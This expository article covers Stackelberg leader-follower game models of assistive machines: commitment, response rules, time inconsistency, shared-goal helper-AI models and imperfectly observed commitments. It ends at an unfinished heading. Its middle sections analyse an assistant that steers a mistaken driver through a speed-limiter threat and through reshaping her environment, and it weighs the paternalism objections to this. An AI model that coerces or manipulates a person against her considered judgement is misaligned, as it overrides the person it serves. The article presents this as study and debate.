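# Leader-follower (Stackelberg) game models of assistive machines: what they established about commitment and information asymmetry

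## The leader-follower game and the meaning of commitment

A Stackelberg game models two decision-makers who choose one after the other. The leader chooses first, anticipating how the follower will react. The follower sees the leader's choice and then does whatever is best for itself. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this situation in 1934, in a book about markets in which one firm dominates another. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied the model to machines that assist people or share a space with them, such as a car merging in front of a human driver, a robot arm helping someone reach for an object, or a language model in training.

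In von Stackelberg's own case, two firms decide how much to produce. Suppose the price is 5,000 minus the total output, and each unit costs 1,000 to make. If both firms decide at the same moment (economists call this Cournot competition), each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one firm can fix its output first, it does best to make 2,000 units. The other firm then makes 1,000, and they earn 2 million and 1 million respectively. Once the second firm has settled on 1,000, the first would like to cut back to 1,500 units, which would bring it 2.25 million. But if the second firm expected that cut, it would produce more. The first firm therefore gains from going first only because it cannot change its choice. Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action in this way before the other player chooses.

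### The leader's problem

Write $x$ for the leader's choice, $y$ for the follower's, and $u_L(x,y)$ and $u_F(x,y)$ for their payoffs. The follower's best response to $x$ is the $y$ that makes $u_F(x,y)$ as large as possible. There may be several, and $BR(x)$ stands for the set of them. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone. It is the usual prediction for players who choose simultaneously. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment and the follower's best response to it, and the leader finds it by solving

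$$\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y).$$

The leader's optimisation contains the follower's, because the leader has to solve the follower's whole problem for a given $x$ before it can evaluate that $x$. The follower's choice is a best response to the leader's, but the leader's choice need not be a best response to the follower's, as with the firm that would have liked to cut back.

The second "max" in the formula determines which response the follower picks when several are equally good for it. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. In the weak version, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) defines it in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a minimum replaces that maximum, and the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls the leader's payoff under the strong rule the "highest leader payoff". If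 the follower's payoff is the same whatever happens, the leader gets its favourite outcome under the strong rule but can get a terrible one under the weak rule. When a machine leads a person, the strong rule assumes enough goodwill that a person who is indifferent between two actions will choose the one that helps the machine.

### A worked example

In the following game the leader picks a row and the follower a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

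| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. Row 1 gives the leader more than row 2 in either column (2 against 1, 4 against 3), so the leader plays row 1. The follower can work this out and picks column 1. The leader gets 2, and this pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium.

If the leader commits to row 2 and the follower can see this, the follower gets 1 from column 2 and nothing from column 1, so it picks column 2 and the leader gets 3. The leader does better by committing to a row that is worse for it in every column, because the commitment changes the follower's choice.

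The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over its actions. Let $p$ be the probability of row 1. Column 1 is then worth $p$ to the follower and column 2 is worth $1-p$. When $p$ is below one half, the follower chooses column 2 and the leader gets $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$. Above one half, the follower switches to column 1 and the leader gets only $1 + p$. At $p = 1/2$ the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets its highest possible payoff, 3.5, if the tie is broken in its favor. Under the weak rule, the tie is broken against the leader, which gets 1.5. The leader then has no best commitment, but it can get as close to 3.5 as it likes by setting $p$ just below one half, at 0.49 or 0.499 for example.

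Garrido-Merchán works through this game and adds that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain. This is a slip, because his own formula gives 3 at $p = 0$, which captures two thirds of the gain from 2 to 3.5. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) uses the same game with the leader's payoffs lower by 1, and there committing to the second row raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.

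Conitzer also explains how to solve larger games of this kind. For each follower action, the leader finds its highest-payoff commitment among those that make the action a best response. It then chooses the best of these commitments. In the example, column 1 is a best response when $p$ is at least one half, which gives the leader at most 2, and column 2 is a best response when $p$ is at most one half, which gives the leader at most 3.5. Finding the best commitment for each follower action is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even at large sizes. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding Nash equilibria in general.

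The mixture helps the leader only if the follower knows the odds but does not see the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin, showed the follower the result and then committed to that row, it would get 2 half the time and 3 the other half. That averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by committing to row 2.

The follower's payoffs in the example matter for assistive machines. The follower gets 1 under simultaneous play, 1 when the leader commits to row 2, and 0.5 when the leader commits to the even mixture. Commitment can raise the leader's own payoff, but whether the follower also benefits depends on how far the two sets of payoffs agree.

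### Why the best commitment does not hurt the leader

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that a leader who commits optimally to a mixed strategy never does worse than in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader can always commit to the strategy it plays in that equilibrium. Every action the follower used there is still a best response, because the leader's strategy has not changed. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and a different commitment may give it more.

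Without the friendly tie rule, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the lowest and highest payoffs in this interval are at least as high as the leader's lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively. In most games the interval is a single number, because the leader can change its probabilities slightly to turn the follower's tie into a strict preference. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Intuitively, as Conitzer explains, finding the leader's best commitment is the same maximization problem as finding its best correlated equilibrium, but without the conditions that keep the leader obedient, and removing conditions cannot lower the maximum.

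The theorem has limits that are easy to forget when a machine takes the leader's role.

- It concerns mixed commitments. Committing to "rock" in rock-paper-scissors is a good way to lose, while committing to play each option a third of the time costs nothing.
- It concerns optimal commitments, which presupposes that the leader can predict the follower's response.
- It concerns two players. With three or more, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail.
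- It concerns full commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied leaders who can bind themselves only to stay within certain subsets of their actions. If those subsets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, the leader ends up somewhere between its simultaneous-play payoff and its Stackelberg payoff. With other arrangements, for instance where subsets can overlap, it may get less than its lowest payoff under simultaneous play.

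*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, in games without accidental ties, an optimal commitment to a single action forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. So if the best commitment gives the leader more than every Nash equilibrium does, it must be a mixture of actions. In the example, committing to row 2 gives the leader more than the Nash payoff without randomising, but it isn't the leader's best commitment.

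### Moving first, and what a leader can commit to

Moving first in time is neither necessary nor sufficient for leading. If the follower can't see the first move, the two might as well choose simultaneously. If the leader can take the move back, the follower has no reason to respond to it. Conitzer makes both requirements explicit: the commitment must be absolute, and the follower must see it before acting. Merely announcing row 2 in the example fails, because the leader would gain 1 by switching to row 1 whichever column the follower picked, and the follower knows this. (A commitment that the follower sees only imperfectly raises difficulties of its own.)

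The simplest commitment a leader can make is to an action. A car that has already pulled halfway into a lane has committed to being there. A leader can also commit to a policy, a rule for what it will do in each situation, such as "brake whenever the gap ahead falls below two seconds". The leader commits to the policy first but may act on it much later, even after the follower has taken some of its own actions. A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses actions partly by chance.

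A response rule goes further by making the leader's action depend directly on the follower's. The leader announces "if you do this, I will do that", the follower chooses its action knowing the rule, and the leader then responds as promised. Game theorists call this a reverse (or inverse) Stackelberg game, and its equilibrium is the leader's best rule together with the follower's best response to it. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) describes the usual way to solve one. The leader picks the pair of actions it most prefers, one for each player, then looks for a rule that makes the follower's action in that pair the follower's best choice.

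In the example the leader's favourite cell is row 1 with column 2, which pays it 4. The following rule gets it there: answer column 2 with row 1, and answer column 1 with row 2. The follower now gets 0 from either column, and if the tie goes the leader's way it picks column 2. (If the leader answers column 2 with row 2 one time in a hundred, the follower strictly prefers column 2 and the leader still gets 3.99.)

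| What the leader does | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses simultaneously | 2 | 1 |
| Commits to row 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Commits to an even mixture | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Commits to the response rule | 4 | 0 |

The rule contains a threat. If the follower chose column 1, the leader would have to answer with row 2 and accept a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2. With stronger forms of commitment, the result depends more on the leader doing things it would rather not do when the time comes.

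*Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014) works out how far a response rule can push the follower by imagining a contest in which the leader's only aim is to minimize the follower's payoff. A response rule can bring about any outcome that gives the follower at least what it could secure by choosing first in that contest. An ordinary commitment has to give the follower at least what it could secure by choosing second, which is never less and often more. In the example, the minimum is 0 under a response rule and 0.5 under an ordinary commitment.

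Control theorists have also long studied response rules as incentives. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) says that, compared with a fixed action, these rules help the leader influence which outcome the game settles on and can help it infer hidden information.

### Open-loop and feedback play

Most assistance unfolds over time, so it matters how long a commitment lasts. For example, a car may be trying to move into the next lane, where a human driver is coming up from behind.

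In open-loop play, the car fixes its manoeuvre in advance, such as five seconds of steering and speed, and the driver responds to the entire plan. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planners of this type, in which the car maximises its reward over a short stretch of road, given the driver's best response to the full sequence of planned actions. In feedback play, the car chooses only its current action, based on where both vehicles are now. The driver sees that action and responds, and the process repeats a moment later. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a merging or overtaking car this way and allows for some randomness in the driver's responses.

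*The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi, 2012) describes the leader's advantage as global in open-loop play and as lasting one stage at a time in feedback play. It also defines an intermediate case, closed-loop play, in which the leader commits at the start to a policy that depends on the state, and the follower reacts to the entire policy. A closed-loop leader and a feedback leader may both react to the traffic around them, but only the closed-loop leader commits in advance to how it will react.

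The leader often has reason to abandon such a promise once the follower has responded to it. Suppose the car's best five-second plan is to pull over firmly and hold its speed, because that plan makes the driver brake early. After three seconds the driver has braked, and a softer manoeuvre would now suit the car better. The plan's firm ending was useful for its effect on the driver's earlier decision, so a car that recalculates now will pick the softer ending. A driver who expects the recalculation has less reason to brake early.

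Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency. According to Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Simaan and Cruz noticed it in closed-loop Stackelberg games as early as 1973. Lü and colleagues prove that it occurs in a simple family of games with linear motion and quadratic costs, in both open-loop and closed-loop play. The leader's equations contain a variable that can be read as the weight of promises already made, and it equals zero at the start of any game. If restarting the game midway never changed the plan, this variable would always be zero. The leader's actions and the state of the system would then also have to be zero throughout, which is impossible if the game starts from a nonzero state.

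Simaan and Cruz's remedy was the feedback solution, which treats each moment as a small Stackelberg game and solves these games backwards from the last, so that the leader never wants to depart from its plan. But it also means the leader can no longer influence the follower through promises about later behaviour.

Many planners for cars fall between open-loop and feedback play. They compute a plan several seconds long, carry out the first fraction of a second, and compute again. If such a planner assumes that the driver responds to the whole plan, it treats the car as committed to actions that it may later change. The choice between open-loop and feedback play also has practical effects in Nash games, which have no leader. In simulated races, *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) found that a car defending its position delayed an overtaking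 rival more with feedback solutions than with open-loop ones.

### Who leads, and who knows what

Anyone who applies the model to an assistive machine has to decide which party leads, because the choice changes the outcome. If the column player in the example leads instead, the row player answers every commitment with row 1, so the column player commits to column 1 and the payoffs are 2 and 1, exactly as in simultaneous play. The column player does better this way than when the row player leads with an even mixture. A person who would do better by leading may not accept the role of follower that a designer has assigned them.

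The other decision concerns information asymmetry, in which one player knows something relevant that the other does not, such as a goal, a capability, or a fact about the world. Stackelberg's leader has to know the follower's payoffs to predict its response. Suppose the follower in the example values the top-left cell at 1.2, but the leader believes it is 1. The leader commits to the even mixture and expects column 2. But column 1 is now worth 0.6 to the follower and column 2 only 0.5, so the follower picks column 1. The leader gets 1.5, less than if it had never committed, whereas committing to row 2 would have brought it 3. The commitment that is best in theory leaves the follower indifferent between the columns, which is where a small error about its payoffs does the most damage.

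Together, the two decisions give four basic assignments. The merging car example comes from the driving research above, and the other three are invented.

| | The machine knows more | The person knows more |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine leads** | A navigation system with live traffic data commits to a way of recommending routes, and the driver decides whether to take them | A car begins to merge without knowing how much of a hurry the driver behind is in |
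| **The person leads** | A wheelchair user pushes the joystick, and the chair, whose sensors have detected a step, adjusts the motion | Someone starts to reach for one of two cups, and a robot arm works out which one and helps |

Real cases often fall under more than one column. The driver behind the merging car knows how rushed she is, and the car has information about its own planned path.

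## Commitment when assistant and person share a goal

In a common-interest game both players always receive the same payoff, so it is an obvious model for an assistant that wants only what the person wants. In the earlier examples, commitment helped the leader by changing what a follower with different interests would do. It therefore matters little here, as long as the players also agree about how the world works.

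### When both players believe the same things

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table and can leave the room by a wide door or a narrow one. Leaving by the wide door is worth 2 to each, leaving by the narrow door is worth 1, and pulling in different directions is worth nothing. Both choosing the wide door is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing the narrow one. If they choose simultaneously, they may settle on the narrow door because each expects the other to choose it. If the robot visibly commits to the wide door, the person follows and both get 2. The commitment selects the better of the two equilibria, and the robot would gain nothing by switching doors after the person follows.

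Chu and Halpern give the general argument in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*. With common payoffs, all joint plans can be ranked on a single scale. The best plan must be a Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one player would produce a better joint plan. Randomising cannot improve on the best deterministic plan, since a random plan is worth the average of the deterministic plans it draws from.

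Several complications of the general game therefore disappear. The leader does no better with a mixed commitment or a response rule than with a plain commitment. Ties are harmless because when the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too. It also doesn't matter who leads. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* describes Rosenthal's concept of a "commitment-robust" Nash equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium whichever player commits first. The best joint plan of a common-interest game always meets this condition.

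The argument still holds under some information asymmetry. In Chu and Halpern's model, each player makes an observation after a chance event and acts on it without knowing what the other saw. The players need to share only the payoffs, the probabilities of the possible situations, and an understanding of who can observe what. But finding the best plan is NP-complete even for two players who each move once, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

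So an assistant with better sensors does not by itself give commitment a new role. *Helper Artificial Intelligent agent*, an undated project outline, notes that a person and an AI may hold different beliefs because they have different information or because they lack a common prior, meaning they would disagree even before seeing any evidence. Chu and Halpern's result covers only the first case.

### The speed limiter

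In one example, a driver can go slowly or fast, and an assistant controls a speed limiter. Slow driving is worth 7 to both. Fast driving is worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The driver thinks it succeeds 95% of the time, but the true figure is 60%, and the assistant knows this. With the limiter on, fast driving is always worth 5.

| | True expected value | Value in the driver's eyes |
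|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 | 7 |
| Fast, limiter off | 6 | 9.5 |
| Fast, limiter on | 5 | 5 |

Left alone, the driver compares 9.5 with 7 and goes fast, which is really worth 6. The assistant can't improve matters at that point, because switching the limiter on would reduce the value to 5. But suppose it commits in advance to switching the limiter on whenever she drives fast. She now compares 5 with 7 and drives slowly, both get 7, and the limiter never comes on. (The example assumes that she believes a threat the assistant would rather not carry out.)

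If the driver knew the true odds, she would drive slowly without any commitment. The whole gain comes from the disagreement.

The assistant commits to a response rule. When a problem is "incentive-controllable", a term used in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), the best such rule gets the machine the outcome it would choose if it controlled both players. The limiter rule achieves this, since its outcome has a true value of 7, the highest in the table.

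The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the limiter comes on with probability $q$, the driver values fast driving at $9.5 - 4.5q$, which is below 7 once $q$ exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. A less certain threat does less damage if she drives fast anyway, but choosing it depends more on knowing her beliefs. A driver who put success at 99% would need a probability above 59%. The certain threat works on any driver, however confident, because her odds of success don't matter once the limiter is on.

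### The helper-AI model

Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) generalized this situation in *Multi-View Decision Processes*. A person and an AI act together over many steps. They share a reward function but disagree about the transition probabilities, which describe how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The AI's model, $\mu_1$, is assumed to be correct, while the person's model, $\mu_2$, may be wrong, and the AI knows $\mu_2$.

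The AI commits to a policy $\pi_1$ at the start. The person observes it and chooses the policy $\pi_2$ that looks best under $\mu_2$. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the expected total reward under each model, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The AI then solves

$$\max_{\pi_1}\ u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^B(\pi_1)), \qquad \pi_2^B(\pi_1) \in \arg\max_{\pi_2} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Ties matter again because two responses that look equally good to the person may have different values under the true model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that the person picks the one that is worse for the AI, as in the weak Stackelberg rule.

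They compare three levels of performance, each at least as good as the next. The first is the best joint plan, which the two would follow if both knew the truth. The second is the AI's best commitment given the person's mistaken model. The third is the naive policy, in which the AI plays its part of the best joint plan and assumes the person will do the same. In the limiter example, the three levels are worth 7, 7 and 6.

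How much can the naive policy lose? Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where the numerator contains the largest gap between the two models' next-state probabilities, summed over the possible next states. This guarantee is weak. With the discount factor of 0.95 from their experiments, the bound is 800 times the gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the total can never exceed 20, so the bound is informative only for gaps below 0.025. A disagreement as large as the driver's (95% against 60%) is a gap of 0.7 and gives a bound of 560. One of the referees in NIPS's reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), published by the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, wondered whether the bounds were saying anything non-trivial.

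Another theorem gives a condition under which the AI can beat the naive policy. Suppose the person responds to the naive policy in some way, and the AI could gain $\Delta$ by adapting to that response if the person stuck to it. The AI can mix the naive policy with the adapted one, using as much of the adapted one as it can without making the person switch. This gains at least

$$\Delta - \frac{\gamma\, d_1}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{d_1}{d_2}.$$

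Here $d_1$ is the difference between the two AI policies' actual effects on the world, $d_2$ is that difference as the person perceives it, and $\delta$ is how strongly the person prefers the current response to the next best one. The guarantee is better when $d_2$ is small, because the AI can then change its policy a lot before the person sees a reason to respond differently.

This theorem covers cases where the assistant works around a mistake, but the speed limiter changes what the person does. The driver responds to the naive policy by going fast, and the assistant's best reply to fast driving is to leave the limiter off, as the naive policy already does. So $\Delta$ is zero and the theorem does not apply, although committing to the limiter gains 1.

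### Computing a policy

Finding the AI's best commitment is NP-hard. This is because the person's choice depends on what the AI has promised to do later, so the current state doesn't contain everything that matters. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give an example in which the best policy depends on which states the players have already visited. They also show that there may be no rule based only on the current state that is best from every starting point.

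Their algorithm finds an approximate solution by working backwards from the last step. In each state it applies Conitzer's method for one-shot games, taking the AI's payoffs from the true model and the person's from the mistaken one. It then records the state's value under each model and moves back one step. Because this is a feedback solution, it can't use promises that the AI would later prefer to break. In the limiter example, if the assistant sets the limiter at the same moment as the driver chooses, the algorithm finds the commitment worth 7. If the assistant sets it one step after her choice, the algorithm solves that last step first and leaves the limiter off, because 6 is better than 5. She drives fast and they get 6. A NIPS referee objected that the method has no bound on how far it falls short of the best policy.

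### What the simulations showed

The experiments use "intervention games", in which the AI controls a system and the person can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty represents the effort of taking over. Without it, a person might always prefer manual control.

In the highway domain, a car chooses between lanes, and the faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. The simulated driver overestimates this risk and prefers a slower lane than is best, which is the opposite of the mistake in the limiter example. The food-and-shelter domain is a five-by-five grid where food appears at random places along one edge and a shelter elsewhere may collapse if nobody maintains it. The simulated human overestimates the relevant probabilities and believes diagonal moves are especially prone to error. Both simulations ran for 100 steps.

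Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared three versions of their algorithm with a naive AI and with an AI that adopted the human's mistaken model. All three did "considerably better" than either alternative. The paper plots the gains but does not quantify them in its discussion. Allowing the AI to randomise helped slightly. A version with one fixed rule for each state did about as well as the deterministic version whose rules could change over time.

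When overriding the AI carried only a small penalty, the naive AI did worse than the AI that shared the human's mistake. The human kept overriding the naive AI, so the pair followed the mistaken plan and also incurred the penalties for overriding. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, a later account of this research, concludes that giving one partner a more accurate view of the world can make the joint result worse unless that partner allows for the other's errors.

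As the penalty for overriding increased, results moved closer to the best joint plan for every method except the one that adopted the human's model. This follows from the set-up, because the human in these simulations is always the one who is wrong, so anything that discourages overriding helps. An experiment in which the AI was sometimes wrong could have produced the opposite result.

The human was simulated and computed an exact best response under a mistaken model, which the AI knew exactly. An earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), relaxed the assumption about the AI's knowledge. It tested helper policies under different versions of that assumption and found that the AI could be useful even when its beliefs about the human were inaccurate. Accurate beliefs aren't needed for the threat to use the limiter with certainty, but they are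 for the threat with a finely chosen probability. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) had an AI infer a simulated person's limitations and nudge that person towards better decisions.

### The argument for steering

The case for steering a mistaken person has three premises:

- The assistant is right about the facts on which the two disagree.
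- The person responds to the policy that the assistant announces.
- The assistant and the person really do have the same goal.

If all three conditions hold, the best commitment serves the person at least as well, by her own values, as a policy that ignores her mistake. The helper-AI model assumes all three, and the limiter example illustrates how much the result depends on each.

Suppose the driver was right and fast driving succeeds 95% of the time. The commitment then lowers the expected payoff from 9.5 to 7, a loss of 2.5, whereas it gains only 1 when the assistant is right. The assistant therefore has to be right in more than five out of seven such disagreements, rather than just over half, for the commitment to help on average.

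The person's response matters because a failed threat leaves the driver worse off than no threat. If she misses or ignores the announcement, she drives fast with the limiter on and gets 5 instead of 6. If she responds, she gets 7. The commitment is worthwhile only if she responds more than half the time. Dimitrakakis and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not plan in the way their model requires, and treat the best response as the end point of a process in which the person adapts to the AI. Each fast trip the driver makes before reaching that point lowers her payoff by 1.

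The shared goal is the hardest premise to check. Suppose the driver is in a hurry and slow driving is worth only 5.5 to her. Even at the true odds she would rather drive fast, for an expected 6. The commitment makes her drive slowly anyway, because 5.5 is still more than 5, and she loses by it. But what the assistant sees before it commits is the same in both cases, a driver who chooses to go fast. It can't tell from this choice whether she misjudges the odds or cares more about time. (An assistant that must first learn the person's goal faces a different game. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023), for instance, the leader learns about a shared reward from a better-informed follower.)

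A result in the helper-AI paper suggests that this difficulty is general. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player stochastic game, including one in which the players want different things, can be rewritten as a game with shared rewards and different beliefs. For example, someone who doesn't care about an outcome behaves just like someone who would care about it but is certain that it will bring no reward. A designer can therefore describe almost any conflict of interest as a mistake on the person's part, and the description will be mathematically valid. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) uses an example with an open conflict, in which a driver wants to go as quickly as possible and the robot's reward depends on keeping drivers below the speed limit. A limiter threat could work in exactly the same way there, but the robot would be enforcing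 the speed limit rather than assisting the driver.

### The paternalism objection

Even if all three premises hold, one may object that the assistant should not do this. The driver is an adult who has made up her mind about a risk, and the assistant changes her choice by making the option she prefers worse, without correcting her mistake. The commitment leaves her 2.5 worse off by her own beliefs. The objection is stronger in the highway simulation, where the AI aims to get a cautious driver to accept more risk than she thinks is right, and she is the one who could be hurt if its model is wrong.

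The method also looks the same whether the motive is good or bad. Saarland Informatics Campus describes a related technique, in which an AI reshapes a person's environment to change their decisions, as technically "a form of an adversarial attack" on the person. The shared goal makes such steering helpful, and the person has to trust that the goal is shared.

The assistant could instead tell her the true odds, and if she accepts them, she will choose to drive slowly. But if her estimate moves only halfway to the true figure, from 95% to 77.5%, she still expects more from driving fast (7.75) than from driving slowly (7). Information can even make a person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two partly overlap, and so counts some of it twice. When the overlap is moderate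 and the AI is weak, the person decides better without the AI's input. This is a poor argument for steering, though, because a weak AI is also unlikely to be right often enough to justify a commitment.

An assistant can also change a person's mind without just giving them a number. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained language models to notice when collaborators' beliefs don't match and to prompt them to re-examine the evidence. The models did better than competing methods on three benchmarks at producing concise, interpretable prompts. An assistant in the car could try such a prompt first and use the limiter only if that fails, although an urgent decision may leave no time for one.

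The best reply to the objection is that the driver can choose the commitment herself. She may know that she tends to be overconfident at the wheel and that the assistant has usually been right when they disagreed. While calm at home, she can ask it to hold her to the limiter, even though she expects to feel sure of herself the next morning. The assistant then enforces her considered judgement over a passing one, so she has a reason to want the threat to be believable. For this she needs an accurate record of past disagreements, a clear description of the rule, and a way to cancel it when she isn't driving.

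This reply does not cover a driver who has considered the record and still believes she is right. She wouldn't agree to the limiter, and the assistant could defend it only by claiming to know better than she does. Whether that is ever enough may depend on whether her driving endangers other people. If it does, there is a case for the limiter that doesn't rely on her own good, but then her payoff is no longer the only one that counts in the game.

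## When a commitment is observed, believed and kept

The speed limiter slows the driver down only if she knows the rule, believes the assistant will apply it, and is right. Most leader-follower models assume all three conditions. In practice, a follower may misread the leader, a leader may not do what it showed it would do, and a follower may mislead the leader in turn.

### When the follower can misread the leader

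In the earlier two-by-two game, the follower wants to pick the column with the same number as the leader's row, and a visible commitment to row 2 gives the leader a payoff of 3, compared with 2 under simultaneous play. Now suppose the follower sees the row only through a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that the leader then loses its entire advantage, rather than the roughly 1% one might expect.

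His argument concerns equilibria in which neither player randomises. Suppose the leader plays row 2 in such an equilibrium. The follower predicts the leader's choice correctly in equilibrium, so it is certain of row 2 before any signal arrives. If the signal then shows row 1, the follower treats this as an error and still picks column 2. The leader could therefore switch to row 1 and get 4 instead of 3, so no such equilibrium exists. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the leader plays row 1, the follower always picks column 1, and the leader gets 2, as in simultaneous play. Even an error rate of one in a million would have this effect. Only a perfect signal avoids the problem, because a follower who sees row 1 then knows that the leader played it.

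Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. Suppose the leader plays row 2 99% of the time and row 1 the other 1%. A signal of row 1 is now as likely to be right as wrong, so the follower is indifferent after seeing it. Let $q$ be the probability that it then picks column 1. (After a signal of row 2 it always picks column 2.) The leader loses 2 whenever the follower picks column 1, so its expected payoffs are

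$$\text{row 1: } 4 - 2(0.99q), \qquad \text{row 2: } 3 - 2(0.01q).$$

These are equal when $q = 25/49$, or about 51%. Neither player can then gain by deviating, and the leader gets 2.99, almost the full value of its commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome exists quite generally when the noise is small, and they proposed a criterion for choosing among equilibria that selects it. Without such a criterion, it is undetermined which equilibrium the players will reach, because the one worth 2 to the leader still exists, as does another mixed one worth 2.01.

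Neither equilibrium describes a person facing a machine very plausibly. Bagwell's follower trusts its theory of the leader more than what it observes, like a driver who sees a car edging into her lane and concludes that she must be mistaken because edging in would lower the car's payoff. The mixed equilibrium requires the leader to depart from its commitment exactly as often as the signal fails. Both equilibria also require the follower to know the leader's payoffs, and few people know what their car or their assistant is maximising.

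### Learning a policy from a few examples

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who knows nothing about the leader's payoffs and relies only on the leader's past actions. The leader commits to a mixed strategy. The follower observes $N$ independent draws from it, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and best-responds to them. The leader knows the follower's payoffs and that the follower will respond this way.

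In the two-by-two game, the leader's best commitment was to play row 1 with probability $p = 1/2$, which left the follower indifferent and was worth 3.5 to the leader. Suppose the follower estimates $p$ from 25 draws. Half the time row 1 comes up 13 times or more, and the follower picks column 1. The leader then gets 1.5 instead of 3.5, for an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to row 2. More draws don't help, because with 2,501 the estimate is much closer to one half but still too high half the time.

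The leader can do better by choosing a smaller $p$, well inside the range where column 2 is the follower's best response. Its expected payoff is

$$f_N(p) = 3 + p - 2\Pr[\hat p_N > 1/2],$$

where $\hat p_N$ is the frequency of row 1 that the follower observes. A smaller $p$ gives up a little of the ideal payoff and makes a wrong response much rarer. For 25 draws the formula gives these values:

| Probability of row 1 | Chance that the follower picks column 1 | Leader's expected payoff |
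|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 3.09 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 3.27 |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 3.20 |
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 |

How far inside the boundary the leader should stay depends on how many draws the follower sees. With 101 draws, $p = 0.4$ is safe enough to give the leader a payoff of about 3.36. With three draws, the best choice is around 0.09, and the payoff is only 3.04. With a single draw, the leader does best not to randomise at all.

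Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the ideal commitment can fall short of its theoretical payoff by a fixed amount, however large the number of observations $N$ becomes. This happens if the leader has two actions, its best commitment is a mixture, and its payoff drops abruptly when the follower switches response. In their example, the ideal payoff is 1/2 and the actual payoff is 0. (They state this for every $N$, but it is exact only for odd $N$. With two observations the payoff is 1/4.) They also prove that moving the commitment away from the boundary where the follower switches works in larger games. The follower's estimate is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the leader should keep slightly more than that distance from the boundary. The loss compared with the ideal payoff then shrinks at nearly the same rate.

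Two kinds of commitment work even when the follower has seen only a few of the leader's actions. The first is a commitment to a single action, which looks the same in every observation. The second is a commitment in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a follower who misjudges the leader can only help it. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, the leader's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when the follower has only one observation.

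Muthukumar and Sahai show that a leader can't gain much by making its policy hard to learn, although that example suggests it might gain something. No commitment beats the ideal payoff by more than an amount that also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so once the follower has seen a fair amount, the leader might as well make its policy easy to learn. They also simulated random security games, in which a defender chooses which of five targets to protect and an attacker watches before striking. The ideal commitment did badly on average, and the repaired one approached the ideal payoff as the attacker observed more.

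The same difficulty arises if the speed limiter comes on just often enough to deter the driver. If she has to estimate that frequency from a dozen trips, she will often underestimate it.

### Showing one policy and playing another

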